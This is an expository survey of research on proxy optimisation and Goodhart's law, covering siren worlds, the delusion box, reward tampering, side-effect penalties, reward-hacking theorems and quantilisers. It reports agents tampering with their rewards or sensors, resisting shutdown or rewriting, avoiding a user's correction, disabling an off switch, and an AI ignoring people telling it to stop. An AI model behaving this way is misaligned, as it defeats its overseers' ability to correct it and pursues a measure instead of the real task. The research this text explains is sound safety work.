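A reader pointed out that a longer search doesn't change the proportions. Acceptable worlds outnumber the others by $10^{20}$ to 1 in every row, so picking at random from the worlds that pass would be equally safe in each. Armstrong answered that the searcher takes the highest-ranked world, so a single siren is enough to make the search fail if it outranks everything else. The longer search then fails because it is more thorough, so Armstrong prefers to search fewer worlds.

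### Do fakes outrank good worlds?

Armstrong's answer assumes that siren and marketing worlds rank highest, which his critics disputed. Armstrong grants that good worlds may be more common, since being happy seems easier than being miserable and convincingly pretending otherwise, but a world's rank doesn't depend on how common that kind of world is.

He argues that fakes would rank higher by imagining two superintelligences that both know how an observer will rate their worlds. One has a population of happy people and lets them act as they like. The other has lifelike puppets and can make them do exactly what the rating rewards. The happy people would rank lower because they also spend time on their own lives, doing things the rating may not reward.

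A critic replied that this doesn't show that the top-rated world is bad. The top-rated world can fall short of the best one without being worse than average. If rating and true value are unrelated among the worlds that pass inspection, the top-rated world is, on average, as good as one picked at random from those worlds. The critic thought even this assumption too pessimistic, because people design the rating to follow true value.

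Another reader suggested why the relationship between looking good and being good might reverse. The two go together across all worlds, but among worlds that already look excellent, real improvements become harder to find, while exploiting a bias in the inspectors stays about as easy. This is close to what Manheim and Garrabrant call extremal Goodhart, where a relationship fails at extreme values. The reader conceded that the best-looking world might still be very good.

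Suppose every honest world gets a rating equal to its true value, and the highest is 10. Siren worlds have a true value of −100. If the best siren gets a rating of 11, a complete search picks it, even though the rating orders all the honest worlds correctly. If the best siren gets only 9, the same search picks an honest world worth 10. So the critic is right that different peaks aren't enough for Armstrong's conclusion, which also requires the best siren to outscore the best honest world. The puppet example makes that plausible for things that can be staged, such as smiles and declarations of happiness, but doesn't establish it for every test.

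Image classifiers, which are programs trained to recognise what a picture shows, offer a small-scale check. A search can alter an image until the classifier rates it as highly as possible. In the discussion of siren worlds, someone proposed looking at the image that a classifier rates as most cat-like. If it looked like a cat to people, that would support the optimists. A reader who had seen such images described mutant cats, typically with three faces and five eyes.

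This is an informal report about a few pictures, but the results have a likely explanation. If eyes and faces make the classifier more confident, a search that can change every pixel can raise the rating by adding more of them than any cat has. By contrast, the highest-rated picture in an ordinary photograph album would probably still show a cat. The images therefore support the claim that the inputs with the highest learned ratings are strange. They are weaker evidence that those inputs are terrible, since the mutants still consist of recognisable parts of cats.

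### The delusion box

The pump's owner and Armstrong's inspectors look at the world itself, but an agent that judges its success by its sensors can pass the test by changing the readings. Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, model this with a *delusion box*, which is any mechanism that lets an agent modify its observations before it receives them. If the world produces the observation $o^e$, the agent receives $o = d(o^e)$, where the agent can choose the function $d$.

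They first consider an agent that maximises a reward between 0 and 1, which arrives as part of its observations. Write $P$ for the probability it assigns to having a delusion box and $\bar r$ for the average reward it expects without using one. If it sets the box to show a constant reward of 1, it expects at least $P$. If it doesn't, it expects at most $P\bar r + (1 - P)$. It will therefore use the box, at the latest, when

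$$P > \frac{1}{2 - \bar r}.$$

An agent that can earn 0.5 by honest work starts using the box once it is two-thirds sure it has one. If honest work earns 0.9, the agent has to be about 91% sure. Being able to earn more honestly makes the agent more cautious, but Ring and Orseau assume that it can become as sure as it needs to by exploring.

Ring and Orseau argue that two other agents would also use the box. An agent with a goal defined by its observations would feed itself the shortest series of observations that counts as success. An agent that tries to predict its next observation would feed itself something easy to predict. Only an agent that seeks knowledge would avoid constant use of the box, because it learns nothing from observations it wrote itself. Ring and Orseau don't claim that these arguments are full proofs.

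A deluded agent may still be dangerous because it has a reason to stop people from switching it off or rewriting it, even if it wants nothing else from the world. Ring and Orseau argue that, in a simplified case where the environment can modify the agent's code, the best policy for a reward-seeking agent is the same as for an agent that wants only to survive. They mention that the goal-seeking agent might hide, negotiate or eliminate threats to reach a safe state before it uses the box.

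### Scoring the model instead of the sensors

Hibbard (2011), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, replies that utility should depend on the agent's model of the world instead of its raw observations. He gives the example that when his dogs are out of sight, he believes they are resting in the kitchen and judges from this that they are reasonably happy. When he watches a film, he doesn't change his beliefs about the real world to match what he sees.

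Hibbard's agent first finds the model $q$ that best explains its history $h$ of actions and observations. It then averages utility over the internal states $z$ that the model might be in:

$$u(h) = \sum_z P(z \mid h, q)\, u_q(h, z).$$

In his first example, the world has three variables, each either true or false. The agent observes two of them and scores 1 whenever it correctly guesses the third. It can also overwrite both of its sensors. One observed variable reveals what the hidden one will be a step later, so an agent that keeps watching can always guess correctly. That variable follows a pattern, with a 1% chance of deviating from it at each step. The agent leaves its sensors alone because overwriting them for one step would force it to rely on the pattern, and its next guess would be right only 99% of the time. If it never looked again, its accuracy would drift towards 50%.

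This agent gains nothing by faking a reading of success, because it knows that it wrote the reading. But Hibbard shows this only for two small examples and doesn't prove it for a broad class of agents. The agent values observation only because it can't predict everything, so in a fully predictable world, it would have no reason to keep observing once its model was accurate.

The method also requires the designer to write a goal in terms of a model that doesn't exist yet. Hibbard's solution is for the designer to describe something, such as the health of a particular person, and for the agent to find the part of its learned model that fits. The description then acts as another test. If the agent picks the wrong part, it will pursue something that matches the description but isn't what the designer meant, even without any self-delusion.

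*Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* concedes that the agent's model has to be accurate. ("Wireheading" means stimulating one's own reward directly. The term comes from experiments in which rats pressed a lever to stimulate their brains.) It argues that an agent with a bad model has simpler problems. For example, someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer may shoot himself while trying to dry his hair. That is a fair point about crude errors, but an agent might have an excellent model overall and still be wrong about the one feature its goal depends on.

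In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, Hibbard (2015) accepts that an agent that learns its goal from people could gain by changing those people, and he treats this as a separate problem from self-delusion. He proposes judging outcomes at one time by the values of people at another time. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016) makes a similar distinction. An agent whose utility depends only on the true state of the world has no incentive to delude itself, but one that is still learning its utility function might shift the evidence towards a function that is easier to satisfy, as a child does by choosing which parent to ask.

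### Two ways to tamper with a reward

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes between an agent that alters the program that calculates its reward and one that alters the information the program receives. A self-driving car would do the latter if it exploited a bug in its GPS receiver to make it appear that it had arrived.

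In their example of an altered program, an agent on a small grid should bring diamonds to a goal area, but the reward program initially rewards rocks by mistake. If the agent passes the user, the user corrects the program. The agent can also change the settings itself. An ordinary reward maximiser makes the program reward both, then collects rocks and diamonds.

One repair is to have the agent judge future outcomes by its present reward program, so that it gains nothing from a more generous one later. But if this agent foresees that a correction will change its behaviour, it avoids the user and keeps collecting rocks. Everitt and colleagues therefore consider an agent that plans as if its present program will govern all its later actions. This agent doesn't avoid the user or touch the settings, so the user corrects it and it collects diamonds.

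In the example of altered information, the agent sees four squares of the grid through a camera, and its reward depends on how many diamonds it sees in the goal area. It can stick pictures of diamonds to the lens. It gets the most reward by covering all four squares with fake diamonds and walking to the goal area.

In principle, a reward program that records all the agent's moves could give reward only for the correct sequence. In this grid, that sequence is one step up, some steps to the right and then a stop. But a designer who knew the sequence could program the agent to follow it and wouldn't need a reward.

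Everitt and colleagues develop Hibbard's idea of basing reward on the agent's beliefs about the world. They show that the agent has no incentive to alter the model that produces those beliefs, provided that it plans as if it will keep its present model, its reward program stays fixed, and the model affects the world only through the agent's actions.

Someone still has to write a reward program that reads the agent's beliefs correctly. A learned model may store beliefs as strings of numbers that nobody designed. The pair (0.9, 0.1) might mean that a diamond is probably in the goal area, but after further training the same pair might mean that it probably isn't. If the reward program misreads some beliefs, the agent can gain reward by getting itself into those states of belief. It has again passed the test without doing the task, though it hasn't deceived itself.

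This is still progress, because the agent leaves its model alone. The relationship between the world and its beliefs therefore stays stable, and people can at least try to interpret those beliefs. But the beliefs can track success only if the agent's observations sometimes reveal it. Everitt and colleagues also leave open how to specify a good reward, and an agent that never tampers with anything will still pursue a look-alike of the target if its reward program rewards one.

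### Keeping the world as if nothing had happened

Designers may also want an agent to avoid damage that they haven't thought to list. One general instruction is to keep the world as it would have been if the agent had done nothing. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, show that this condition has look-alikes too. They study agents that receive, at each step,

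$$r - \beta\, d(s; s'),$$

where $r$ is the reward for the task, $s$ is the actual state of the world and $s'$ is a *baseline* state for comparison. The function $d$ measures how far apart the two states are, and $\beta$ sets the weight of the penalty.

The simplest baseline to compare the world with is its starting state. In one grid world, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi to a hungry person. Once he eats it, the starting state can't be restored. An agent that uses this baseline may therefore take the sushi off the belt, although its only task is to reach another square. If the baseline is instead the state the world would be in had the agent never acted, the person eats the sushi in the baseline too, so the agent has no reason to interfere.

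This *inaction baseline* causes trouble when the agent's task is to change what would have happened. In another grid world, a vase is moving along a belt and will break at the end. The agent gets 50 points for taking it off the belt. If the agent had done nothing, the vase would have broken, so an unbroken vase counts as a difference from the baseline. The agent collects its reward and then puts the vase back on the belt. Krakovna and colleagues call this *offsetting*.

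Suppose the task lasts 20 steps, the agent saves the vase at step 3, and it loses 1 point for each later step in which the world differs from the baseline, the world in which the agent did nothing. If the agent leaves the vase safe, it loses 17 points and ends with 33. If it puts the vase back and the vase breaks after 4 of those steps, it loses only 4 points and ends with 46. Once the vase breaks, the world matches the baseline exactly, even though the designer wanted the agent to save the vase.

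Krakovna and colleagues change the baseline to branch off from the previous step, so they compare the world with what would have happened if the agent had done nothing instead of its last action. The agent may still be penalized for taking the vase off the belt, but only once. At the next step, doing nothing leaves the vase safe in both worlds, so there is no continuing penalty to escape.

A direct comparison with this *stepwise inaction baseline* would miss delayed damage. The vase is still whole just after the agent puts it on the belt, and by the time it breaks, the agent's earlier action is part of the baseline, so the vase breaks there too. Krakovna and colleagues therefore compare two futures in which the agent does nothing further, one starting after the action and the other from the baseline. The vase breaks only in the first, so the agent is penalized for putting it on the belt.

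For the distance $d$, they propose *relative reachability*, which measures how much harder it has become to reach other states:

$$d(s; s') = \frac{1}{N}\sum_x \max\big(R(s'; x) - R(s; x),\, 0\big).$$

Here $N$ is the number of states, and $R(s; x)$ is higher when the agent can get from $s$ to $x$ more easily. They also tested simpler and broader measures, using agents that learned by trial and error.

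In the vase world, relative reachability with the inaction baseline led to offsetting when $R$ gave less credit for states that take longer to reach. Saving the vase left the agent further from states with a broken vase, which counted as a loss. When $R$ counted only whether a state could be reached at all, saving the vase carried no penalty because the agent could always put it back, so the agent had nothing to offset. With the stepwise baseline, none of the measures tested led to offsetting.

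The experiments used small grids and gave the agent a perfect simulator for working out what would happen if it did nothing, and the researchers don't claim to have solved the problem of side effects. The choice of measure also mattered in a test with an off switch. With the original inaction baseline, agents penalized only for losses of reachability disabled the switch, while agents penalized for any difference left it alone. But a penalty for every difference can also discourage useful changes.

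Removing the incentive to offset also has a drawback, because people sometimes want an agent to undo its effects. If an agent opens a door to carry something through, it has no reason under the stepwise baseline to close the door afterwards, since doing nothing would leave it open.

"Doing nothing" is also hard to define. Krakovna and colleagues describe an agent driving along a winding road. If it stopped acting at any point, the car would crash. The agent is therefore not penalized for spilling coffee in the car, because the coffee would have spilled in the crash anyway. They suggest a baseline in which the car keeps following the road, but a designer would have to find a suitable baseline for each new task.

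## Why a proxy and its target come apart under optimisation

A lamp held to a temperature sensor and a picture of a three-faced cat both score well on a test without being what anyone wanted. The lamp scores well because it interferes with the measurement, and the picture because it is unlike any the classifier learned from. Manheim and Garrabrant sort such failures into four kinds, according to what breaks the relationship between the proxy and the target.

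### Four Goodhart effects

*Regressional Goodhart* requires only an imprecise measure. An employer who hires the person with the highest test score will probably get someone who is able but also had a good day, so the new employee will usually be less able than the score suggests. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this effect unavoidable with any imprecise measure.

*Extremal Goodhart* occurs when a search pushes the proxy to values where its usual relationship with the target no longer holds. For example, an instrument may read too low in winds stronger than it was built for, so a rule linking its readings to storm damage fails in the worst storms. An oversimplified formula can also fail at extremes. Suppose a plant that gets $w$ litres of water a week grows by $10w - w^2$ millimetres. A gardener who has never tried more than half a litre might conclude that it grows by $10w$ millimetres.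 At half a litre she is wrong by only a quarter of a millimetre, but at 10 litres she expects 100 millimetres of growth and gets none.

In *causal Goodhart*, someone acts on the proxy, or on something connected to it, and this changes the relationship between the proxy and its target. For example, a teacher who drills general exam technique can raise her students' results on two tests whose scores used to be correlated. Once every student has the technique, it no longer explains the differences between them, so a score on one test predicts the other less well. The teacher who alters grades is another example.

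*Adversarial Goodhart* involves a second agent with its own goals. Suppose a lender ranks applicants by a score that equals their ability to repay plus a quirk of the formula. A broker could send the lender applicants who bring a high commission and whom the quirk favours. When the lender accepts the highest scorers, it accepts many of the broker's clients. Manheim and Garrabrant also include the cobra bounty here, because the bounty gave people a reason to raise the number that the authorities were watching.

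The ways an agent games a condition only partly fit these categories. Making the condition true is a causal effect, as when the robot at the concert bar hands out wristbands. It is also adversarial from the designer's side, because the robot pursues the reward she gave it and not her purpose. The arsonist that puts out its own fires fits less well. Its score correctly counts the fires it puts out, but the designer wrongly assumed that fires would start without its help.

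Look-alike worlds are an extremal effect when a search finds them among strange possibilities, as in the cat example, and a causal effect when the agent produces them by tampering with a sensor.

Sorting outcomes is the hardest to classify. It is causal in the sense that a surgeon who turns away a risky patient changes what determines her average. However, in Manheim and Garrabrant's simple models, each state of the world has a fixed proxy score and a fixed value, and sorting can work even if every score and value is correct.

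### The best of a thousand options

The regressional effect is the easiest to calculate. An option's proxy score is $M = G + \xi$, where $G$ is its value on the target and $\xi$ is the error. Suppose $G$ and $\xi$ are independent and both follow a standard normal distribution, the bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Someone picks the option with the highest proxy score out of 1,000.

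The largest of 1,000 standard normal numbers is about 3.24 on average. The proxy is the sum of two such numbers, so its standard deviation is $\sqrt 2$, and the winning score averages $3.24 \times \sqrt 2 \approx 4.6$. To find the target value that goes with it, use

$$E[G \mid M = m] = \frac{\text{Var}(G)}{\text{Var}(G) + \text{Var}(\xi)}\, m = \frac{m}{2}.$$

The winner therefore scores only about 2.3 on the target. The other 2.3 of its proxy score is error, even though the errors average zero over all the options. Selecting on the target itself would yield an option that scores 3.24.

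Choosing the option with the highest proxy score is still useful, even though that score overstates the option's target value. An option picked at random is worth 0 on average, and searching more options keeps improving the result. With a million options, the chosen one scores about 6.9 on the proxy and 3.4 on the target.

### Errors with heavy tails

This depends on how quickly large errors become rare. A distribution is *heavy-tailed* if its extreme values become rare more slowly than any exponential curve. Suppose the target values are still standard normal, but the error is always at least 1 and exceeds any larger number $x$ with probability $1/x^2$. One error in 100 is above 10, and one in 10,000 is above 100. The average error is now 2 instead of 0, but adding the same amount to every option doesn't change which one scores highest.

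| Options compared | Proxy, normal error | Target, normal error | Proxy, heavy-tailed error | Target, heavy-tailed error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 18 | 0.3 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 56 | 0.08 |
| 1,000,000 | 6.9 | 3.4 | 1,800 | 0.003 |

When a proxy's error is heavy-tailed, picking the highest-scoring of 100 options is slightly better than picking at random, but comparing more options loses nearly all of that gain. The winner of a very large search has an enormous proxy score but is hardly better than a random option.

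A winning score could come from error alone or from real target value plus a smaller error. With normal error, a score of 4.6 could come from a target value of 0 and an error of 4.6, or from a target value of 1 and an error of 3.6. The smaller error is about 60 times as likely, so the score is strong evidence that the option has some real value. With heavy-tailed error, a score of 56 could come from a target value of 0 and an error of 56, or from a target value of 1 and an error of 55. The smaller error is only about 6% more likely, so the score is almost no evidence about the target.

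Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove general versions of both results for someone who accepts any option above a threshold $t$. They require the target and the error to be independent. Suppose that when the sum of two errors is very large, this is almost always because one of them is very large, and that extreme target values are sufficiently rarer than extreme errors. Then

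$$\lim_{t \to \infty} E[G \mid G + \xi \ge t] = E[G],$$

so extreme selection does no better than none. But if large errors become rare faster than any exponential curve, and the target has no upper limit, the expected target value grows without limit as $t$ rises.

Thomas and Kwa first presented this analysis in the online essay *When is Goodhart catastrophic*. One reader thought "catastrophic" was the wrong word for ending up where one started. The reply was that a random outcome may be terrible if a very capable system produces it.

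Other readers disputed the assumption of independence. One cited smiles, which usually indicate happy people but would indicate nothing in a world full of lifelike dolls. The error in this proxy depends on what kind of world the search has reached, so it doesn't behave like random noise.

A comment on the essay also gives an example in which smaller errors make the result worse. The target is standard normal, and the error is independent and normal with a standard deviation of 2, so a higher threshold keeps raising the expected target value. Removing the error from every option whose target value is above 1 or below −1 makes the measure more accurate, but the best options can no longer get a lucky error, so mediocre ones fill the top of the ranking. The expected target value then stops improving as the threshold rises. Its limit is 1, because an option worth nearly 1 needs slightly less luck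 than the other mediocre ones, though the comment gives the limit as 0.

### Useless, harmful or benign

These cases differ in what happens to the target. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, call the law *weak* when optimising the proxy further is useless and *strong* when it is harmful. They test this by looking at the correlation between proxy and target among the highest-scoring options.

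In their simplest weak case, the target is equally likely to have any value from 0 to 1, and the error follows an exponential distribution. This distribution is memoryless, meaning that when the error exceeds some level, the expected excess is the same whatever that level is. Once the proxy threshold for accepting an option is high enough, raising it further therefore doesn't change the average target value of the accepted options. That average is 0.9 if the mean error is 0.1. If the mean error is 1, it is 0.58, only slightly above the 0.5 expected from a random pick.

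They also show that a high correlation offers little protection when large errors are common. As a rough guide, they suggest that selecting fewer than the top 14% of options can be counterproductive when the overall correlation is 0.99. Selecting the top 1% safely would require a correlation of about 0.99995.

Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, define the outcomes by the target's expected value as the threshold rises:

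| Outcome | Correlation among top options | Expected target value |
|---|---|---|
| No Goodhart | Stays positive | Approaches its maximum |
| Benign | Approaches zero | Approaches its maximum |
| Weak | Not part of the definition | Stays below some level short of its maximum |
| Strong | Not part of the definition | Approaches its minimum |

In the first example with 1,000 options, the proxy's correlation with the target weakens harmlessly among the top options. The correlation is 0.71 over all options but only about 0.24 among those that score above 4.6. The proxy is then a poor guide to which of the top options is better, but the top options as a group keep improving as selection on the proxy gets stricter.

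The two papers classify the heavy-tailed example differently. It is strong by El-Mhamdi and Hoang's definition, because among the highest scores, higher scores go with lower target values. It is weak by Majka and El-Mhamdi's definition, because the target returns to its average rather than falling to its minimum.

The 2025 paper's main addition is to let the error depend on the target. If both are normal, with variances $a$ and $b$ and covariance $c$, and the target varies more than the error, then for high thresholds

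$$E[G \mid M > m] \approx \frac{a + c}{a + b + 2c}\, m.$$

With $a = 4$ and $b = 1$, the target accounts for 80% of a high score if the target and error are independent. The share falls to 71% if $c = 1$, because good options then tend to have positive errors too, and rises to 100% if $c = -1$. The outcome is benign in all three cases.

Dependence matters more when the error is heavy-tailed. In Majka and El-Mhamdi's other example, the target is never negative and averages 1. The worse an option is, the more likely it is to have a huge error, so a search for high scores finds the worst options and the target approaches 0. They report that the target falls faster if the error's tail is lighter. For instance, if the error exceeds $x$ with probability $1/x^2$, the target averages about 0.001 among options that score above 30. If the probability is $1/x^3$, it averages about 0.00004.

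That comparison holds the score fixed, but far fewer options score above 30 in the second case. If someone accepts the top 1 in 900 options by proxy score, the accepted options are worth about 1/900 under either tail. Changing the tail in this example stretches or compresses the errors without changing their order, so the lighter tail is no worse for a given degree of selection.

### Goodhart's Curse

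Someone who wins an auction has probably overestimated the item's value. If the item is worth \$10 to everybody and each person bids \$10 plus a random error, no bidder is biased, but the highest bid usually contains a large positive error. The *optimizer's curse* extends this to any choice of the option with the highest estimated value. Yudkowsky combined it with Goodhart's law and called the result *Goodhart's Curse*.

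According to *Goodhart's Curse*, an article in the online encyclopedia Arbital, an agent that powerfully optimises a proxy tends to select options where the proxy most overstates the target. The agent doesn't have to look for these errors. In the example with 1,000 options, the chooser considers only the total score and still picks an option with an error of 2.3. A more capable agent searches more options, so it finds larger errors.

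Because of the curse, picking the highest estimate also favours options that are hard to assess. In Arbital's example, five actions are each worth \$10, and the errors in their estimated values have a standard deviation of \$2. Another five are each worth −\$20, and their errors have a standard deviation of \$100. Someone who picks the action with the highest estimate will choose a bad one about nine times in ten.

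A statistical remedy is to pull each estimate towards what one expected beforehand, with less reliable estimates pulled further. Suppose the chooser knows that such actions are worth −\$5 on average, with a standard deviation of \$15. An estimate of \$80 for one of the uncertain actions then falls to about −\$3, while an estimate of \$10 for one of the others stays close to \$10. In the example with 1,000 options, the remedy halves every score. This makes the forecast accurate, but the same option still wins because every option is equally uncertain.

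The remedy relies on knowing how large the errors are. If the chooser underestimates the uncertainty of a few options, a wide search is likely to pick one of them.

Arbital says that nobody has written down convincing conditions for when the curse applies. It credits Garrabrant with the observation that picking the highest proxy score is normally still the best way to get a high target value. It adds that the damage may occur in only one direction. A world optimised for happiness would contain more smiles than usual, but a world optimised for smiles could consist of tiny molecular smiley faces and contain no happiness.

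### Leaving something out

A proxy can perfectly measure everything it covers and still fail because it leaves something out. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a world with $L$ attributes that people value, such as a website's advertising revenue and its users' well-being. True utility $U$ is continuous and rises with every attribute. The robot's proxy is also continuous and rises with every attribute it includes, but it includes fewer than $L$.

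Resources are limited, so a state $s$ of the world is feasible only if $C(s) \le 0$, where the cost $C$ is continuous and rises with every attribute. Each attribute also has a lower bound. The robot changes the world gradually, and its proxy score approaches the highest feasible value.

Their first theorem is that if the world settles into a final state, every attribute the proxy omits ends up at its lower bound. If one of these attributes were still above its bound, the robot could reduce it slightly without lowering the proxy score, then spend the freed resources on an attribute the proxy includes. That would raise the score, so the state couldn't have been final.

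*Against Proxy Optimization* (Neth, 2026) gives an example with two attributes, happiness $x$ and beauty $y$. True utility is $x + y$, neither attribute can go below 0, and resources limit the world to states where $2^x + 2^y \le 20$. The best state has both at about 3.32, for a utility of 6.64. A robot that maximises happiness alone as its proxy pushes beauty down to 0 and happiness up to 4.25. If both started at 3, utility falls from 6 to 4.25.

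Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's main theorem concerns how far optimising an incomplete proxy can lower utility. It assumes that for every utility level $u$, the states that satisfy $C(s) \le 0$ and have utility of at least $u$ form a *compact* set, which here means closed and bounded. Roughly, anyone who keeps changing the world in one direction will either run out of resources or bring utility below $u$. Under this condition, utility eventually falls to any chosen level or lower, provided that some attribute the proxy omits has a low enough lower bound. They also prove the converse, that if this guarantee holds for every incomplete proxy, the compactness condition must hold.

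The proof starts with all the feasible states whose utility is at least some level $u$. This set is compact, so one of these states has the highest proxy score. Moving resources in that state from an unmentioned attribute to a mentioned one gives a feasible state with a higher proxy score, as long as the lower bound allows the reduction. The robot's score approaches the highest feasible value, so it eventually exceeds the best score available at utility $u$ or more. From then on, utility is below $u$.

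In the example, suppose beauty could fall to −5. The robot would gain only 0.07 more happiness by letting it fall that far, but utility would end at about −0.7.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that the condition holds in some familiar cases, such as when each attribute contributes separately to utility and to resource use, each extra unit of an attribute uses at least some minimum amount of resources, and extra units add less and less utility for the resources they use. One reader of *When is Goodhart catastrophic* found the result unsurprising and perhaps misleading. If every improvement uses resources, no change can improve two attributes at once without using more resources, but some real changes do.

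### Two replacements for compactness

Neth objects that the compactness condition is both too weak and too strong. It is too weak because it doesn't show that the proxy does harm in the actual world. If happiness and beauty both start at 2, maximising happiness raises utility from 4 to 4.25. The condition holds here, but the lower bound on beauty stops the robot before the damage outweighs the gain.

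The condition is too strong because it excludes every utility function with a lower limit, and such a limit need not make the proxy any safer. Neth maps the example's utility into the range from 0 to 1 with a function that keeps all states in the same order. The robot still ends up in the same inferior state, but the condition fails because the set of states above a low enough utility level is no longer bounded.

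Neth proposes two other conditions. One, *Minimal Balance*, requires every feasible state with the highest true utility to have at least one unmentioned attribute above its lower bound. The robot's final state has none, so it can't have the highest true utility. This holds in the example whatever state the world starts in, but it doesn't imply that the robot makes things worse than they were.

*Actual Balance* does imply this. It requires some unmentioned attribute to start above its lower bound, and every feasible state with that attribute at its lower bound to be worse than the starting state. The example satisfies this condition if both attributes start at 3, because no state without beauty has a utility above 4.25, but not if they start at 2.

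Actual Balance comes close to assuming the conclusion, because the first theorem already shows that the robot drives the attribute to its lower bound. It is still useful because people can judge whether it holds. Neth gives the example of a university department that maximises its number of publications. Someone who believes that no number of insignificant papers could make up for losing the significance of the department's present work has reason to expect that maximising the proxy will eventually do harm.

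The argument also applies to a proxy that is merely correlated with the target, because the first theorem doesn't require true utility to rise with every attribute. But the argument covers only the final state, not how long a proxy remains useful, and it leaves out uncertainty, other agents and events that the robot doesn't control.

### Why almost every proxy is hackable

A designer might hope for a proxy that is incomplete but never misleading. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, define what this would take. Write $J_1(\pi)$ and $J_2(\pi)$ for the expected total of two rewards under policy $\pi$. The rewards are *hackable* if there are two policies with

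$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi').$$

They are *unhackable* if no such pair exists, so that a change which improves one total never lowers the other.

Suppose a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to its owner. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic alone above cleaning the other two rooms. Now suppose the proxy gives 1 each for the attic and the bedroom but nothing for the kitchen. If the robot either definitely cleans or definitely doesn't clean each room, this proxy is unhackable, because it never ranks a worse set of rooms above a better one.

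This changes if the robot can act at random. Suppose one policy cleans only the attic with probability 0.1 and otherwise cleans nothing, while another always cleans only the kitchen. The first policy scores 0.1 on the proxy and the second scores 0, but the owner values them at 0.1 and 1, so the proxy ranks the worse policy higher.

Skalse and colleagues prove that the problem is general. Two rewards are unhackable over the set of all stochastic policies (those that may choose actions at random) only if they rank all policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same total. Neither case helps the designer, because a proxy that ranks policies exactly as the target does leaves out nothing that matters, and a constant proxy gives no guidance.

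The proof relies on the fact that expected reward is linear. Write $F^\pi(s,a)$ for the expected number of times that policy $\pi$ takes action $a$ in state $s$, with later occasions counting for less if the agent discounts the future. Then

$$J(\pi) = \sum_{s,a} R(s,a)\, F^\pi(s,a).$$

Each policy is a point whose coordinates are these counts, and each reward function defines a direction in which the total rises. In two dimensions, policies with equal totals lie on a line at right angles to that direction. If two rewards have different directions, their lines cross, and a wedge between the lines contains points where one reward is higher than at the crossing and the other is lower. Stochastic policies fill the space around a point, so some policy always lies in the wedge. The wedge disappears only if the two rewards have the same direction or one has no direction.

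Considering only policies that are nearly optimal according to the proxy, or only those that are nearly deterministic, doesn't prevent the proxy and target from disagreeing. Each set still includes every policy in some small region. Any such region, however small, contains two policies where switching from one to the other raises the proxy but lowers the target.

The wedge can fit into a gap in a finite set of policies. Skalse and colleagues prove that for any reward and any finite set containing at least two policies with different counts, there is another reward that is unhackable with respect to the first, ranks the policies differently and isn't constant. They gradually rotate the direction of the original reward until two policies tie, which must happen before any two can swap places in the ranking. A finite world has finitely many deterministic policies, which is why the proxy for the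 attic and bedroom worked.

Even then, small differences in value can matter. If the rooms are worth 1, 1.5 and 2, a proxy that gives 1 for each is unhackable for deterministic policies. If the kitchen is worth 3 instead of 2, the proxy is hackable, because it gives the attic and bedroom together a higher score than the kitchen alone, even though they are worth only 2.5.

Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is very strict. Two rewards count as hackable if they rank even one pair of policies in opposite order, however small the difference and even if no learning process would find those policies. The definition also treats the two rewards alike, so a policy that scores badly on the proxy but has a very good effect counts as much as the reverse. They note that such cases are unlikely in practice, since an agent learning to wash dishes probably won't solve climate change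 on the way. The theorem therefore rules out a guarantee that covers every policy, but it doesn't show that a given agent will find a harmful one.

### When maximising the proxy is the best choice

Armstrong argues that an agent which knows its proxy is imperfect may still do best to maximise it. Suppose a robot has 100 minutes to divide between tasks A and B. Its proxy rewards A, but there is only a 60% chance that its designer wants A, and a 40% chance that she wants B. Each minute spent on the task she wants is worth 1 point. On average, spending all the time on A earns 60 points, splitting it evenly earns 50, and spending it all on B earns 40. The robot should therefore spend all its time on A, even though there is a 40% chance that this will achieve nothing.

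On this view, people who fear the result must know something about the target that the calculation leaves out, such as that human values have diminishing returns. If $x$ minutes on the right task are worth $\sqrt{x}$, spending all 100 minutes on A is worth $0.6 \times 10 = 6$, while spending 69 minutes on A and 31 on B is worth about 7.2.

Human values are also complicated, so any particular guess about them is probably wrong. Suppose there are 99 possible tasks, and the proxy's task has a 2% chance of being the right one while each of the others has a 1% chance. If returns are linear, the robot should still spend all its time on the proxy's task. With the square-root returns, doing so has an expected value of only 0.2, compared with about 1 for the best division of its time. Maximising the proxy therefore gives only 20% of the best available value, down from 83% when there were two tasks.

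Neglecting something people value can also be disastrous. In the original example with two tasks and linear returns, suppose the designer loses 100 if B is right and the robot doesn't work on it at all. Spending all the time on A is now worth $60 - 40 = 20$, and spending a single minute on B instead raises this to 59.8.

In each case, the robot that avoids the extreme still maximises expected utility. It does better because its designer has told it more about how the proxy might be wrong. Armstrong's argument therefore supports including such facts in the agent's goal, but it doesn't show that an ordinary proxy is safe to maximise.

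Arbital warns that the curse also applies to this extra information. Suppose a designer defines human values by some property of human brains and leaves the AI to work out the details. While the AI is uncertain, it treats people's objections as evidence and acts cautiously. Later it examines a brain closely and learns that the definition, which was wrong from the start, implies that people should get heroin. The AI is now certain of its goal, so it no longer treats people's objections as evidence about it, even when they shout at it to stop.

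## Limiting how hard a proxy is pursued

If the damage comes from extreme proxy scores, a designer can keep the proxy and optimise it less. She can compare fewer options, as Armstrong suggests for siren worlds, or keep the agent close to behaviour people know to be acceptable.

### Quantilisers

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed an agent of this kind called a *quantiliser*. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarises the design. The agent starts from a *base distribution* $D$, which gives each action a probability, such as the chance that a person would take it. It ranks the actions by expected utility and keeps the highest-ranked ones that together make up a fraction $q$ of the base probability. Then it picks one of these at random, in proportion to their base probabilities. With $q = 1$ it imitates the base distribution, and as $q$ approaches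 zero it becomes a maximiser.

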